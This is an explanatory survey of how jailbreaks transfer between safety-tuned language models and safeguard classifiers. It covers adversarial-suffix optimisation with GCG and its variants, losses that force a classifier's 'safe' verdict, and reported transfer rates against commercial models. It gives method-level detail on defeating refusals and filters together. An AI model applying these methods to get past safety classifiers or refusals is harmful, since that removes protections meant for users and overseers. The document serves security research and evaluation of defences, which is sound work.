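# How jailbreak attacks transfer between safety-tuned language models and safety classifiers

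## What is being attacked, and what does it mean for an attack to transfer?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content that its safety training or filters are meant to block. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose that people wrote by trial and error. Others come from a program that adds a string of tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes) to a request and keeps altering the string until the response changes. Researchers call this string an adversarial suffix, and it often looks like gibberish. A jailbreak transfers when it also works on a model that wasn't used to create it.

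Transfer matters because it lets an attacker develop an attack string privately on a downloaded model and then use it against one that nobody outside the company can inspect. Companies offer many of their strongest models only through a chat window or a paid interface, while other developers publish theirs in full.

### Refusals inside the model, classifiers outside it

After its first round of training, a language model simply continues text, whether or not the text is harmful. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, until it answers ordinary questions and declines harmful ones. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they preferred. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) mentions a newer method, deliberative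 alignment, in which reasoning models learn the company's written safety policies directly. Both methods produce a safety-tuned model. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce its refusals and its answers, and a refusal is just one of the many things it might write.

A safeguard model is a separate classifier that labels a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange as safe or unsafe, without changing the model it guards. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) likewise distinguish model-level defences, which alter the language model, from system-level defences, which are added around it, and call filtering the most widely used defence in production. A safeguard pipeline is a safety-tuned model with one or more safeguard models before or after it.

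An attack on a safety-tuned model succeeds only if the model writes a harmful answer, perhaps several paragraphs long, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to make it give the wrong label. An attack on a pipeline that combines the two must do both. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, counts a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model still produces harmful content. Achieving one aim can make the other harder. For example, an unreadable suffix that suppresses the chat model's refusals also makes the prompt statistically improbable, and the survey describes early filters that block such prompts.

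A classifier's position in the system determines what text it receives. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle with vinegar and water. An input classifier receives only that question, before the chat model begins to answer. The chat model then writes, "Fill it halfway with equal parts of both, bring it to the boil, leave it for an hour, and rinse twice." An output classifier receives only this answer, which mentions neither the kettle nor vinegar, so it has to label instructions whose purpose is not stated. An exchange classifier receives both the question and the answer, which together make the purpose obvious.

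Anthropic has tried both arrangements. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired an input classifier with an output-only classifier that checked the answer as the chat model generated it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced that pair with an exchange classifier, because some answers look innocuous until one knows the request. The exchange classifier checks the prompt first and then re-examines the growing answer in batches of tokens. Paid attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The lower rate fits the kettle example, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, attackers would have found about four in 226,000 queries. The two systems also guarded different chat models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this difference matters little.

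### How safeguard models arrive at a label

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a language model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Each input contains an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation and the required output format. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The first word is a single token, so its probability also serves as a score. In some training examples, the developers deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe", so that the verdict would depend on the list supplied rather than a fixed notion of harm.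 *SingGuard* (2026) nonetheless places Llama Guard among guardrails with a typically fixed label set. This somewhat understates its flexibility, since Inan and colleagues report some success with new policies without retraining, though the model was trained on only six categories of harm.

Prompt Guard 2, also from Meta, has the narrower task of detecting recognisable forms of explicit jailbreaks, whatever their subject. It isn't meant to catch harmful requests in plain words, so "evading Prompt Guard" means something different from "evading Llama Guard". It checks user prompts and also third-party text, such as a web page that an AI agent has opened, which may contain instructions planted for the agent to follow (prompt injection). Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, built it on DeBERTa, a family of small text-classification models, in versions with 86 million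 and 22 million parameters. On a private English benchmark, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks at a setting that flagged 1% of benign prompts, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor.

gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open-weight reasoning models, with 120 and 20 billion parameters, that judge content against a written policy supplied by whoever runs the system. They return a conclusion along with the reasoning that led to it. A conventional classifier, as OpenAI points out, never receives the policy. It infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples and has to be retrained when the rules change. However, the reasoning takes time and computing power, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes a strict internal test that gave credit only when the model matched the correct label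 under every policy at once. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was fine-tuned from.

The jailbreak section of the same document measures how often the safeguard models produce unsafe text when used as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against. It does not measure whether a jailbreak can make them mislabel harmful content, which matters to anyone using them as filters.

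Other safeguard models reduce the whole judgement to a single token. Mistral's Shieldstral, a model of three billion parameters, takes a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" together with the content. *Shieldstral* (2026) defines its score from the raw values, *z*, that the model computes for "yes" and "no" as the next token:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

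If "yes" gets a value of 2 and "no" a value of 0, the score is about 0.88. The model flags content when the score is above 0.5, which happens exactly when the value for "yes" is larger than the value for "no". The label therefore depends only on the gap between the two values, and an attacker who can push that gap below zero changes the label. Google's earlier ShieldGemma works almost identically. *ShieldGemma* (2024) adds two adjustable constants to the formula, one that sharpens or flattens the score and one that draws it towards one half, but the published tests used values at which neither has any effect.

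According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, Shieldstral ties the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard on a group of text safety benchmarks but trails it 91.3% to 94.1% on policies that differ from those in Shieldstral's training. These scores measure accuracy on prepared test sets, not on inputs that an attacker has optimised against the classifier.

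Some safeguards output a label or probability directly instead of writing a verdict. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with two classification heads, which are small output layers that produce labels. One head labels the prompt, and the other labels each token of the answer as it appears. Cunningham and colleagues also use linear probes, which compute a probability of harm from a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed internally. A probe takes almost no extra compute, and because it relies on the chat model's internal state, it is not fully separate from the model it guards.

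This variety makes safeguard models hard to compare. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public models and needed parsing rules to convert their yes-or-no answers, tagged scores and labelled lines into a common verdict. Two of the ten sometimes skipped the verdict and wrote the harmful content instead, which shows that a safeguard built from a language model can still behave like one. Only three of the 18 safeguard models that *TRACE* (2026) compares explain their judgements. Some newer kinds work outside the usual chat setting, such as the guardrails for an agent's sequence of actions that *UniGuard* (2026) includes among its baselines.

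### Access, source and target

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights, which allow the attacker to compute gradients that indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. Suffix optimisers use these gradients to lower the token-forcing loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to produce an output the attacker has chosen. Black-box access means seeing only the model's outputs. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) keeps a public leaderboard of attacks that also has a label for intermediate access, where the attacker can see the probabilities of output tokens but not the weights.

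Anyone can get white-box access to Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Shieldstral or gpt-oss-safeguard, because their developers have published the weights. Outsiders can access Anthropic's classifiers only as part of a running service. Wang and colleagues use the same terms to describe the defender's access. In their survey, a "white-box guardrail" is one that needs the internals of the model it protects, regardless of what the attacker can see.

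In a transfer experiment, researchers optimise an attack on one model, the source, and then try it on another, the target. The target can be an open model, provided that its gradients and outputs had no influence on the attack.

The idea is older than chatbots. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that the researchers had trained with other settings or on other pictures. Such inputs became known as adversarial examples, and crafting them on one network to attack another became a standard technique. Results from images do not automatically carry over to text, because an attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly but can only swap a token for a different one.

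### Four things that go by the name of transfer

Writers on jailbreaks use "transfer", and claims such as "this attack works on every major model", for at least four different findings.

| What the attacker reuses | What changes | Role of the new target in making the attack | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suffix | The request | The model stays the same | Universality |
| One suffix | The model | None | Transfer |
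| One technique, in new words | The vendor | Varies; often some trial and error | Shared technique |
| One algorithm | The model and the suffix | The algorithm optimises against it | Rerun attack |

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) pairs universality with transfer in its title, and later writers have tended to conflate them. But working across requests is independent of working across models. A suffix might work for nearly every request on its source model and fail on all others, or it might work for a single request on five models. The meaning of "universal" has also changed. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently gets past a model's safeguards on most of the target questions in one field, such as chemical weapons. Unlike a fixed suffix, a strategy can be reworded for each question.

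Sharing a technique is the loosest kind of transfer. Someone who wraps a request in a role-play on one company's model and then tries the same idea on another's will usually adjust the wording. Success with both suggests that the two companies' training has a gap in common, but it is little evidence that any particular text would have worked unchanged. Attackers clearly do reuse techniques. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe common jailbreaks as repetitive and rich in patterns, and this regularity makes a detector as small as Prompt Guard feasible.

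The rerun attack is the one most likely to be mistaken for transfer. Suppose a researcher runs a suffix optimiser on model A and gets a suffix that works, then runs it again from scratch on model B and gets a different suffix that works there. The algorithm has succeeded on both models, but neither result is transfer, because each suffix was optimised against the model it defeats, and transfer requires a target that played no part in the optimisation.

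Rerunning an attack requires suitable access to each new target and a full search each time, while a suffix that transfers needs neither gradients nor a new search. A transferred suffix can therefore threaten a model whose weights are private, which a gradient-based rerun cannot do. Mazeika and colleagues compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. A method that scores well on all of them has been shown to work repeatedly, but the comparison tests whether a single string transfers only where the strings came from a different model.

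A system that withstands attack strings optimised against other models may still fail when an attacker optimises strings against it directly. Chao and colleagues therefore treat attacks transferred from an undefended model as giving only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, and they ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence being tested.

### The requests that researchers test with

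Each of these experiments needs a list of harmful requests, and four lists are used repeatedly. AdvBench, released with the 2023 paper on universal and transferable attacks, has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. It reserves 410 of the 510 for final testing so that nobody tunes an attack or a defence on them.

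JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 misuse requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic to expose models that refuse too much. It includes requests from AdvBench (18%) and from HarmBench and a related competition (27%), so similar results on these sets are weaker confirmation than they seem. ClearHarm, from the research organisation FAR.AI, consists of clearly harmful requests. This matters most when testing safeguard models, because a classifier that labels a borderline request "safe" may be correct.

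## How is an adversarial suffix optimised?

To attack any of these requests automatically, an optimiser needs a number to lower. Attackers base this number on how likely the model is to write one short piece of text that a complying model might write, and search for a suffix that makes that text likely. They don't use the total probability of a harmful answer because such an answer can be worded in a vast number of ways, and *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding up the probabilities of all of them is impractical.

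### The token-forcing loss

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on all the text so far. Call the request *x*, the suffix *s* and the tokens of the attacker's chosen text *y*₁ to *y*ₖ. The token-forcing loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes exactly those tokens in that order:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_k \mid x, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(y_i \mid x, s, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

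Suppose the target has two tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and, once the first is in place, gives the second a probability of 0.8. The probability that it writes both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the loss is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. The first token contributes about 0.11 and the second about 0.22. If a different suffix raises the second probability to 0.95, the loss drops to about 0.16. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to write the target. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the loss as the "surprise" of the target tokens.

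The attacker supplies the target text and gets the probabilities the model assigns to it in a single pass, without waiting for the model to generate anything.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Andy Zou and colleagues explain why the usual target is an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. Their intuition is that a model that has begun to comply will probably carry on. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because it would fit only one of the many ways to answer a single request. A single agreeable first word is too little, because a suffix that changed the subject could also produce it, and the model would then go on to something harmless.

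### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Ordinary gradient descent lowers a loss by moving each adjustable number slightly in the direction that reduces it. This does not work directly on tokens. A token's number in the vocabulary is only a label, so token 501 is not a slightly larger version of token 500. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the attacker could in principle adjust smoothly, but a small step away from one token's embedding almost always lands on a point that corresponds to no token.

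An attacker could instead try every possible single-token replacement in the suffix and keep the best. For a ten-token suffix and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, each change would take about 300,000 runs of the model.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the algorithm that Zou and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient to shorten the list. It represents the token at each position as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the current token, and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry of that row. This gives a number *g* for every token in the vocabulary. Replacing token *a* with token *b* should then change the loss by roughly

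$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_b - g_a$$

The current token's value, *g*ₐ, is the same for every candidate at that position, so the most promising replacements are the tokens with the most negative values. One gradient computation ranks the whole vocabulary at every position.

These rankings are only estimates. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but swapping a token is a large one, and *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) calls the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the resulting loss. GCG therefore randomly samples single-token changes from its shortlists, runs the model on each altered suffix, and adopts the one with the lowest actual loss. Suppose the current loss is 2.0, and the gradient predicts 1.1 for token B and 1.4 for token C. When GCG runs the model, B gives 2.3 and C gives 1.6. GCG keeps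 C, computes gradients for the new suffix, and repeats the process.

The published algorithm adopts the best suffix in the sample even when its loss is higher than the current suffix's. The loss can therefore sometimes rise, which may help the search escape a local minimum.

GCG differs only slightly from an earlier method, AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions. Zou and colleagues tested how often each method could make a model reproduce a harmful string word for word, using the same number of candidates per step. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, GCG succeeded for 88% of strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama 2, the figures were 57% and 3%.

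### Continuous relaxations and random search

Another family of methods, continuous relaxations, optimises the suffix as continuous values and then converts the result back into tokens. These methods tend to fail at the conversion step, because the optimiser may find embeddings that give a very low loss, but the nearest real tokens can behave quite differently. This loss of performance is known as the projection gap.

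PEZ is meant to close this gap. Before each loss computation, it replaces the adjustable embeddings with those of the nearest real tokens, then uses the resulting gradient to update the adjustable embeddings. GBDA, another relaxation, adjusts a set of probabilities over the vocabulary at each position. Neither produced an exact match in Zou and colleagues' test on harmful strings. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026), Çakar, Guan and Kehe also found that PEZ did poorly at jailbreaking.

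Gradient-free methods need only the value of the loss. The simplest, random search, changes the suffix at random and keeps the change if the loss falls. Genetic algorithms maintain a population of candidate prompts and combine parts of the better ones. A search that lowers the token-forcing loss still needs access to the probabilities of the target tokens, which an ordinary chat window doesn't display.

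*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 optimisers from all these families on four open models. It gave each method the same limit on computation and ranked them by how low a loss they reached on 15 harmful requests. GCG's average rank was about 4.5, while PAL, a variant that draws its candidates slightly differently, averaged about 3. PEZ and GBDA were among the weaker methods, but they were the only relaxations in the software, so the results may not reflect how newer relaxations perform.

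The most informative entry was RAL, a copy of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers. Its average rank was about fifth, too close to GCG's for the difference to be statistically meaningful. RAL still ranked about two places behind PAL, so the gradient helps, but much of the method's strength evidently comes from trying many candidates and measuring the actual loss of each. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) also relies on measuring the actual loss. It replaces GCG's computed gradient with a prediction that takes less compute. The prediction need not be exact because the method still uses the true loss to choose which change to keep.

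Hiding a model's gradients therefore hinders an attacker less than the name "Greedy Coordinate Gradient" suggests. Attacks are harder when the service also withholds token probabilities.

### One suffix for many requests and several models

A suffix optimised for one request on one model has no explicit reason to work anywhere else. To aim for more, the attacker adds up the losses. If *j* runs over the requests and *m* over the source models, the objective becomes

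$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{j} -\log p_m\left(y^{(j)} \mid x^{(j)}, s\right)$$

Each request has its own target opening, but all requests share one suffix. Summing the loss over requests is meant to make the suffix work across them, and summing over models to make it transfer.

Suppose there are two source models, A and B, and two candidate suffixes. The first suffix has a loss of 0.1 on A and 3.0 on B, so the models write their targets with probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.05. The second has losses of 0.6 and 0.7, or probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.50. An optimiser using only model A would keep the first suffix. One that adds the two losses would keep the second, because its total is 1.3 rather than 3.1. The hope is that a suffix that works on both models depends on something they have in common, and that a third model has it too. Minimising the summed loss does not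 guarantee this, because the sum does not include the third model.

The version of GCG for several requests starts with one of them and adds the next only when the suffix works on those already included. It limits the size of each gradient before adding them together, so that no single request dominates. When the suffix is optimised on several models, the entries in their gradients line up only if the models split text into the same tokens, because each gradient has one entry per vocabulary token. Zou and colleagues used versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, which are both fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA and share its vocabulary. This made the gradients easy to add, but it also means that the source models were closely related. The resulting suffixes worked on several commercial models, with very uneven success.

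The evidence that one suffix can work on many requests is more straightforward for a single model. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix over 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others, where it succeeded on 98% with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama 2. On Llama 2, the shared suffix succeeded on 88% of its 25 training requests, compared with 56% for suffixes optimised separately for each request. The two tests used different numbers of requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that optimising over many requests at once can produce stronger suffixes.

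Suffixes can be somewhat universal even when they are not optimised to be. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif produced 1,200 GCG suffixes on a small Gemma 2 model, each optimised for a single request, and paired them with about 750 other requests, for nearly 900,000 prompts in all. Most of the suffixes worked on at least 2% of the requests, but that is a low bar (roughly 15 requests), and the suffixes varied greatly in strength.

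### Forcing an answer and forcing a verdict

The same algorithms work against a safeguard model, because the token-forcing loss can use any target text. The attacker replaces the compliant opening with the verdict "safe", or with "no" for a model that answers whether the content breaks a rule. If the safeguard outputs a label directly, the attacker lowers the negative log-probability of the wrong label. Ben-Tov and Sharif express all these cases in a single formula, in which only the model, the loss and the target differ. They ran GCG against Prompt Guard 2 and found one suffix that made it accept most of the prompt injections they tested, including some that were not used in the optimisation.

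Attackers can also aim for false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes altering an image so that a safeguard model labels harmless content "unsafe". The simplest version of the attack lowers the loss on that word, either alone or together with a particular category of harm, but it did not work reliably when the text accompanying the image varied.

| | Attack on a chat model | Attack on a safeguard model |
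|---|---|---|
| Output the attacker forces | An opening that agrees to the request | The verdict "safe", or its equivalent |
| Text the model receives | The conversation | The conversation, often inside instructions to classify it |
| What must happen afterwards | The model has to continue with a harmful answer | Nothing, because the verdict is the result |
| What a very low loss establishes | The model will probably write the opening | The model will give the wrong label |

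The last row shows the most important difference. For a yes-or-no safeguard like Shieldstral, a score of 0.88 for "yes" means a loss on "no" of −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. Because there are only two labels and the threshold is one half, the label flips when that loss falls below ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss alone therefore determines whether the attack has succeeded. A chat model has no such threshold, because the loss covers only the opening of the response and the harmful content comes after it.

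A suffix that achieves one of these aims need not achieve the other. The chat model and the safeguard usually have different weights, so a string that lowers a loss computed with one set of weights may not lower a loss computed with the other. The aims also differ. A suffix can make a chat model more compliant while leaving the harmful request legible, so a safeguard that reads the request can still label it correctly. A suffix might also cause the safeguard to label a request harmless without making the chat model any less likely to refuse it. If the safeguard is an output classifier, the suffix can affect its label only by changing the chat model's answer.

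In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) ran AutoDAN, an attack based on a genetic algorithm, against a large Llama 3 chat model. They then gave the resulting prompts to Llama Guard 2, which had not been used in the search. It flagged 71.6% of them before the chat model responded. The remaining 28.4% got through, but this doesn't show that the attack caused the misses, because Llama Guard 2 might have passed some of the same requests in plain words.

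An attacker who wants to defeat both the language model and the safety classifier can add their two losses together and search for a single suffix that minimises the sum. That suffix may be mediocre against each model.

### When a low loss misleads

Even on the source model, an attack can reach a low loss and still fail. Zhu and colleagues ran GCG against four chat models with 50 harmful requests and labelled the 800 responses by hand. They counted an answer as a success only if it was complete, realistic and on topic. About 90% of the attacks failed. The models refused outright less often when the loss was lower, but more of their answers stopped after the opening or strayed from the request. One model answered a question about planting a bomb with gardening advice. More than 80% of the attacks with the lowest loss still failed. Failures remained common even when the researchers inserted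 the compliant opening themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's results seem to suggest the opposite. In their comparison of 14 methods, the optimisers that reached the lowest losses generally also produced the most successful jailbreaks, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But this correlation is between the methods' average ranks, so many individual low-loss suffixes could still fail. It also doesn't measure how often any method succeeds. The loss can therefore be a reasonable guide to which optimiser is stronger even if it poorly predicts whether a given suffix works.

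Some suffixes also affect more of the answer than its opening, which is the only part the loss targets. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif supplied the opening themselves and found that attacks generally still succeeded more often with GCG suffixes than with random ones. Since the opening was already fixed, the suffixes must have affected the rest of the answer.

The standard target can be a bad fit for a particular model. Zhu and colleagues observed that Llama 3 rarely begins an answer with the word the standard target requires. When they changed the target to an opening the model would use more naturally, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests on Gemma 3, replacing the standard target with text from a jailbroken copy of the model made the typical suffix more than 1.5 times as universal, but changing the loss function brought no consistent gain.

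Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) connect this problem to transfer in *Guiding not Forcing*. They describe the prompts that jailbreak a model as a region that partly overlaps with other models' regions. Requiring an exact wording confines the search to a small part of the source model's region, which may lie outside the overlap. The later tokens of the target can be especially restrictive because they may depend on how a model formats its answers. Suppose the source model gives the first target token a probability of 0.95 but a later line break only 0.30, because it usually uses a different layout. The first token contributes 0.05 to the loss and the line break 1.20. The optimiser will then work mainly on making the line break more likely in the source model, which does not help against a model that formats its answers differently.

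Their experiments support the first part of this account better than the second. With Llama 3 as the source model, relaxing the requirement for an unnatural opening raised the attack's success rate on that model from 31.5% to 51.0%, and also ignoring the later target tokens raised it to 85.2%. With Llama 2, the first change raised the rate from 50.8% to 81.7%, but with both changes it was 77.8%.

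A suffix can also fit its source models too closely. Zou and colleagues tracked one optimisation run on four source models and repeatedly tested the current suffix on black-box models. In the first half of the run, the loss fell steeply and the success rate on the black-box models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the success rate began to decline. This was a single run, but an attacker who chose the suffix by source loss alone could easily have missed an earlier one that transferred better.

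## How often do suffixes transfer between safety-tuned models?

Published transfer rates range from 0% to 100%. Most suffixes have low success rates on well-defended models that weren't used to create them, but a few transfer widely. The highest rates tend to come from experiments that select those few in advance or try many suffixes on every request.

### The first transfer results

The best-known figures come from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on Vicuna models and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco models, using 25 harmful requests for each. They added the suffixes to 388 test requests and sent them to commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose weights they could not see. They counted an answer as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, which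 sometimes required human judgement.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix in the last row is the other three joined end to end. People usually quote this row, or the slightly higher figures in the paper's text (87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4), but these figures are for an attacker who gets several attempts at each request. None of the three original suffixes worked on half of the requests to any of these models. The joined suffix, used alone, worked on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% to GPT-4.

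As the first row shows, GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests without any attack, so the Vicuna suffix added 26.5 percentage points to reach 34.5%. PaLM 2 faced a harder test than the other models because the researchers sampled eight answers to each of its prompts and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. With four suffixes, PaLM 2 had up to 32 chances to fail on a request, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models had four.

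Claude 2 resisted the suffixes almost completely. Zou and colleagues got one harmful answer from it by setting up the request in an earlier exchange. One of them also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and the model then complied with nearly all of them. A person adapted the attack to the target in both cases, so these two results don't measure transfer.

The suffixes worked even more often on open models, succeeding close to 100% of the time on several that were not used to optimise them. One of these was Pythia-12B, but it complied about as often when the user only asked it to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, so its result is weak evidence of how well the suffixes work.

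### A broader test finds little transfer

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested suffixes, which they call adversarial triggers, across 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. They first published the work as *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. The later title is clearer because the finding concerns transfer, not universality.

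A model's robustness depended heavily on how its developer had trained it to refuse. Models trained on preferences between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, and significantly more robust than models only fine-tuned on examples. But preference training does not guarantee robustness. OpenAI used it for GPT-3.5, the easiest commercial target for Zou and colleagues' combined suffixes, and Meta used it for Llama 2, which could still be jailbroken with suffixes optimised directly on it.

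Part of the disagreement may come from how much suffixes vary. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) optimised a separate suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests, using one open model at a time. They tested every suffix on all 50 requests and five open models, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes were broadly universal and transferable.

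If one suffix in ten transfers, a researcher who makes five has a 59% chance of getting none that transfer. Another researcher using the same algorithm might get one that transfers on the first try. Huang and colleagues reran GCG with ten random starting points and confirmed that the resulting suffixes varied considerably in strength. The variation was partly luck, but some requests also consistently produced better suffixes than others.

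The exceptional suffixes sometimes worked better than attacks made for a particular request. On Llama 2, GCG suffixes tried only on the request they were made for succeeded 34% of the time, while the single best suffix worked on 88% of all requests. In the transfer tests, the best suffix had a success rate of 94% on Vicuna and 92% on an early Mistral model, but transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 was fairly low.

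These open-model figures somewhat overstate how well the attack would work in practice. Huang and colleagues optimised the suffixes without using the target model, but for each pair of source and target they counted only the one of 50 suffixes that worked most often on the target. Someone attacking a model for the first time would not know which suffix to send.

### Later attacks that transfer better

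Yang and colleagues tested their idea that forcing an exact wording keeps an attack from transferring. They optimised one attack string over 20 HarmBench requests on Llama 3 8B, then tried it once on each of 200 requests to seven other models. The HarmBench classifier judged the answers, and each figure is the average of three runs. With the usual forced wording, the average transfer rate was 18.4%. With their improved attack it was 50.3%. (This attack puts its string before the request, so it is strictly a prefix, not a suffix.)

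Most of the gain came from including the target opening in the input, which guides the model to begin its answer that way. This change alone raised the average to 44.8%. Ignoring the later target tokens alone lowered it to 14.1%. With Llama 2 as the source, including the opening raised the average from 20.5% to 49.3%, and ignoring the later tokens as well added only 0.6 points. The later tokens therefore seem to matter much less for transfer than Yang and colleagues' account suggests.

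The seven targets also differed widely, and only Yi-1.5, at 58.8%, was near the average of 50.3%. Its rate varied greatly from run to run. Vicuna complied with 88.2% of the requests, Alibaba's Qwen2 with 87.5%, GPT-3.5 with 72.2%, Llama 2 with 21.0%, GPT-4 with 13.5% and Google's Gemma with 10.7%. Replacing Vicuna and Qwen2 with two models as resistant as Gemma would have lowered the average to about 28%.

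Huang and colleagues tried a different improvement, IRIS, which adds a second term to the loss. The optimiser has to make a compliant answer likely and also weaken activity inside the source model that is associated with refusing. They used only Llama 3 as the source, chose the best of 50 suffixes on one set of requests, and tested it on 50 other requests. The IRIS paper reports success rates of 76% on GPT-4o, 66% on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model.

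Those rates come from a version of IRIS built on AutoDAN, which starts from a jailbreak that a person wrote. The results on GPT-4o show how much this matters:

| Optimiser | Starting text | Usual loss | With the IRIS term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | No hand-written jailbreak | 2% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | Hand-written jailbreak | 56% | 76% |

The IRIS term adds 20 points in both rows, while switching from GCG to AutoDAN adds 54. The starting text may not account for that whole difference, since the two optimisers also differ in other ways. Still, the 76% figure is poor evidence about gibberish suffixes. Much of what carries over to GPT-4o may be a persuasive technique that people already knew.

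The same prompts also worked on a version of Llama 3 hardened with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful output. The best transferred prompt succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests, compared with 2.5% for ordinary GCG with full access to the hardened model. A transferred attack can therefore beat a weak direct attack on the target. The source and target models were closely related, which probably helped.

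In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 existing suffixes, which had been optimised on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and used it to produce new ones with little compute. They tried 100 suffixes on each of 100 AdvBench requests and counted a request as a success if gpt-oss-safeguard-20b labelled any of the answers as a violation. The success rate was 99% on GPT-3.5 and 45% on GPT-4o.

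Attacks that don't look like gibberish can also transfer. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) restricted attacks to pairs of tokens that are reasonably common in ordinary text. They varied the strictness of this limit and tried the resulting attacks on GPT models and strong open models. Success rates stayed high on most of these targets at every setting. However, their strongest attack wraps the request in a hand-written template, so the optimised tokens may again explain only part of the success.

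### One suffix, the best suffix or any suffix

A transfer rate depends heavily on how many suffixes the attacker may try. Suppose a researcher has three suffixes and tests them on three requests:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Suffix B | Works | Works | Fails |
| Suffix C | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The researcher could truthfully report a success rate of 33%, 67% or 100% from the same nine answers. Three of the nine combinations work, so a suffix picked at random succeeds 33% of the time. The best suffix, B, succeeds on 67% of the requests. If the attacker may try all three suffixes, at least one works on every request.

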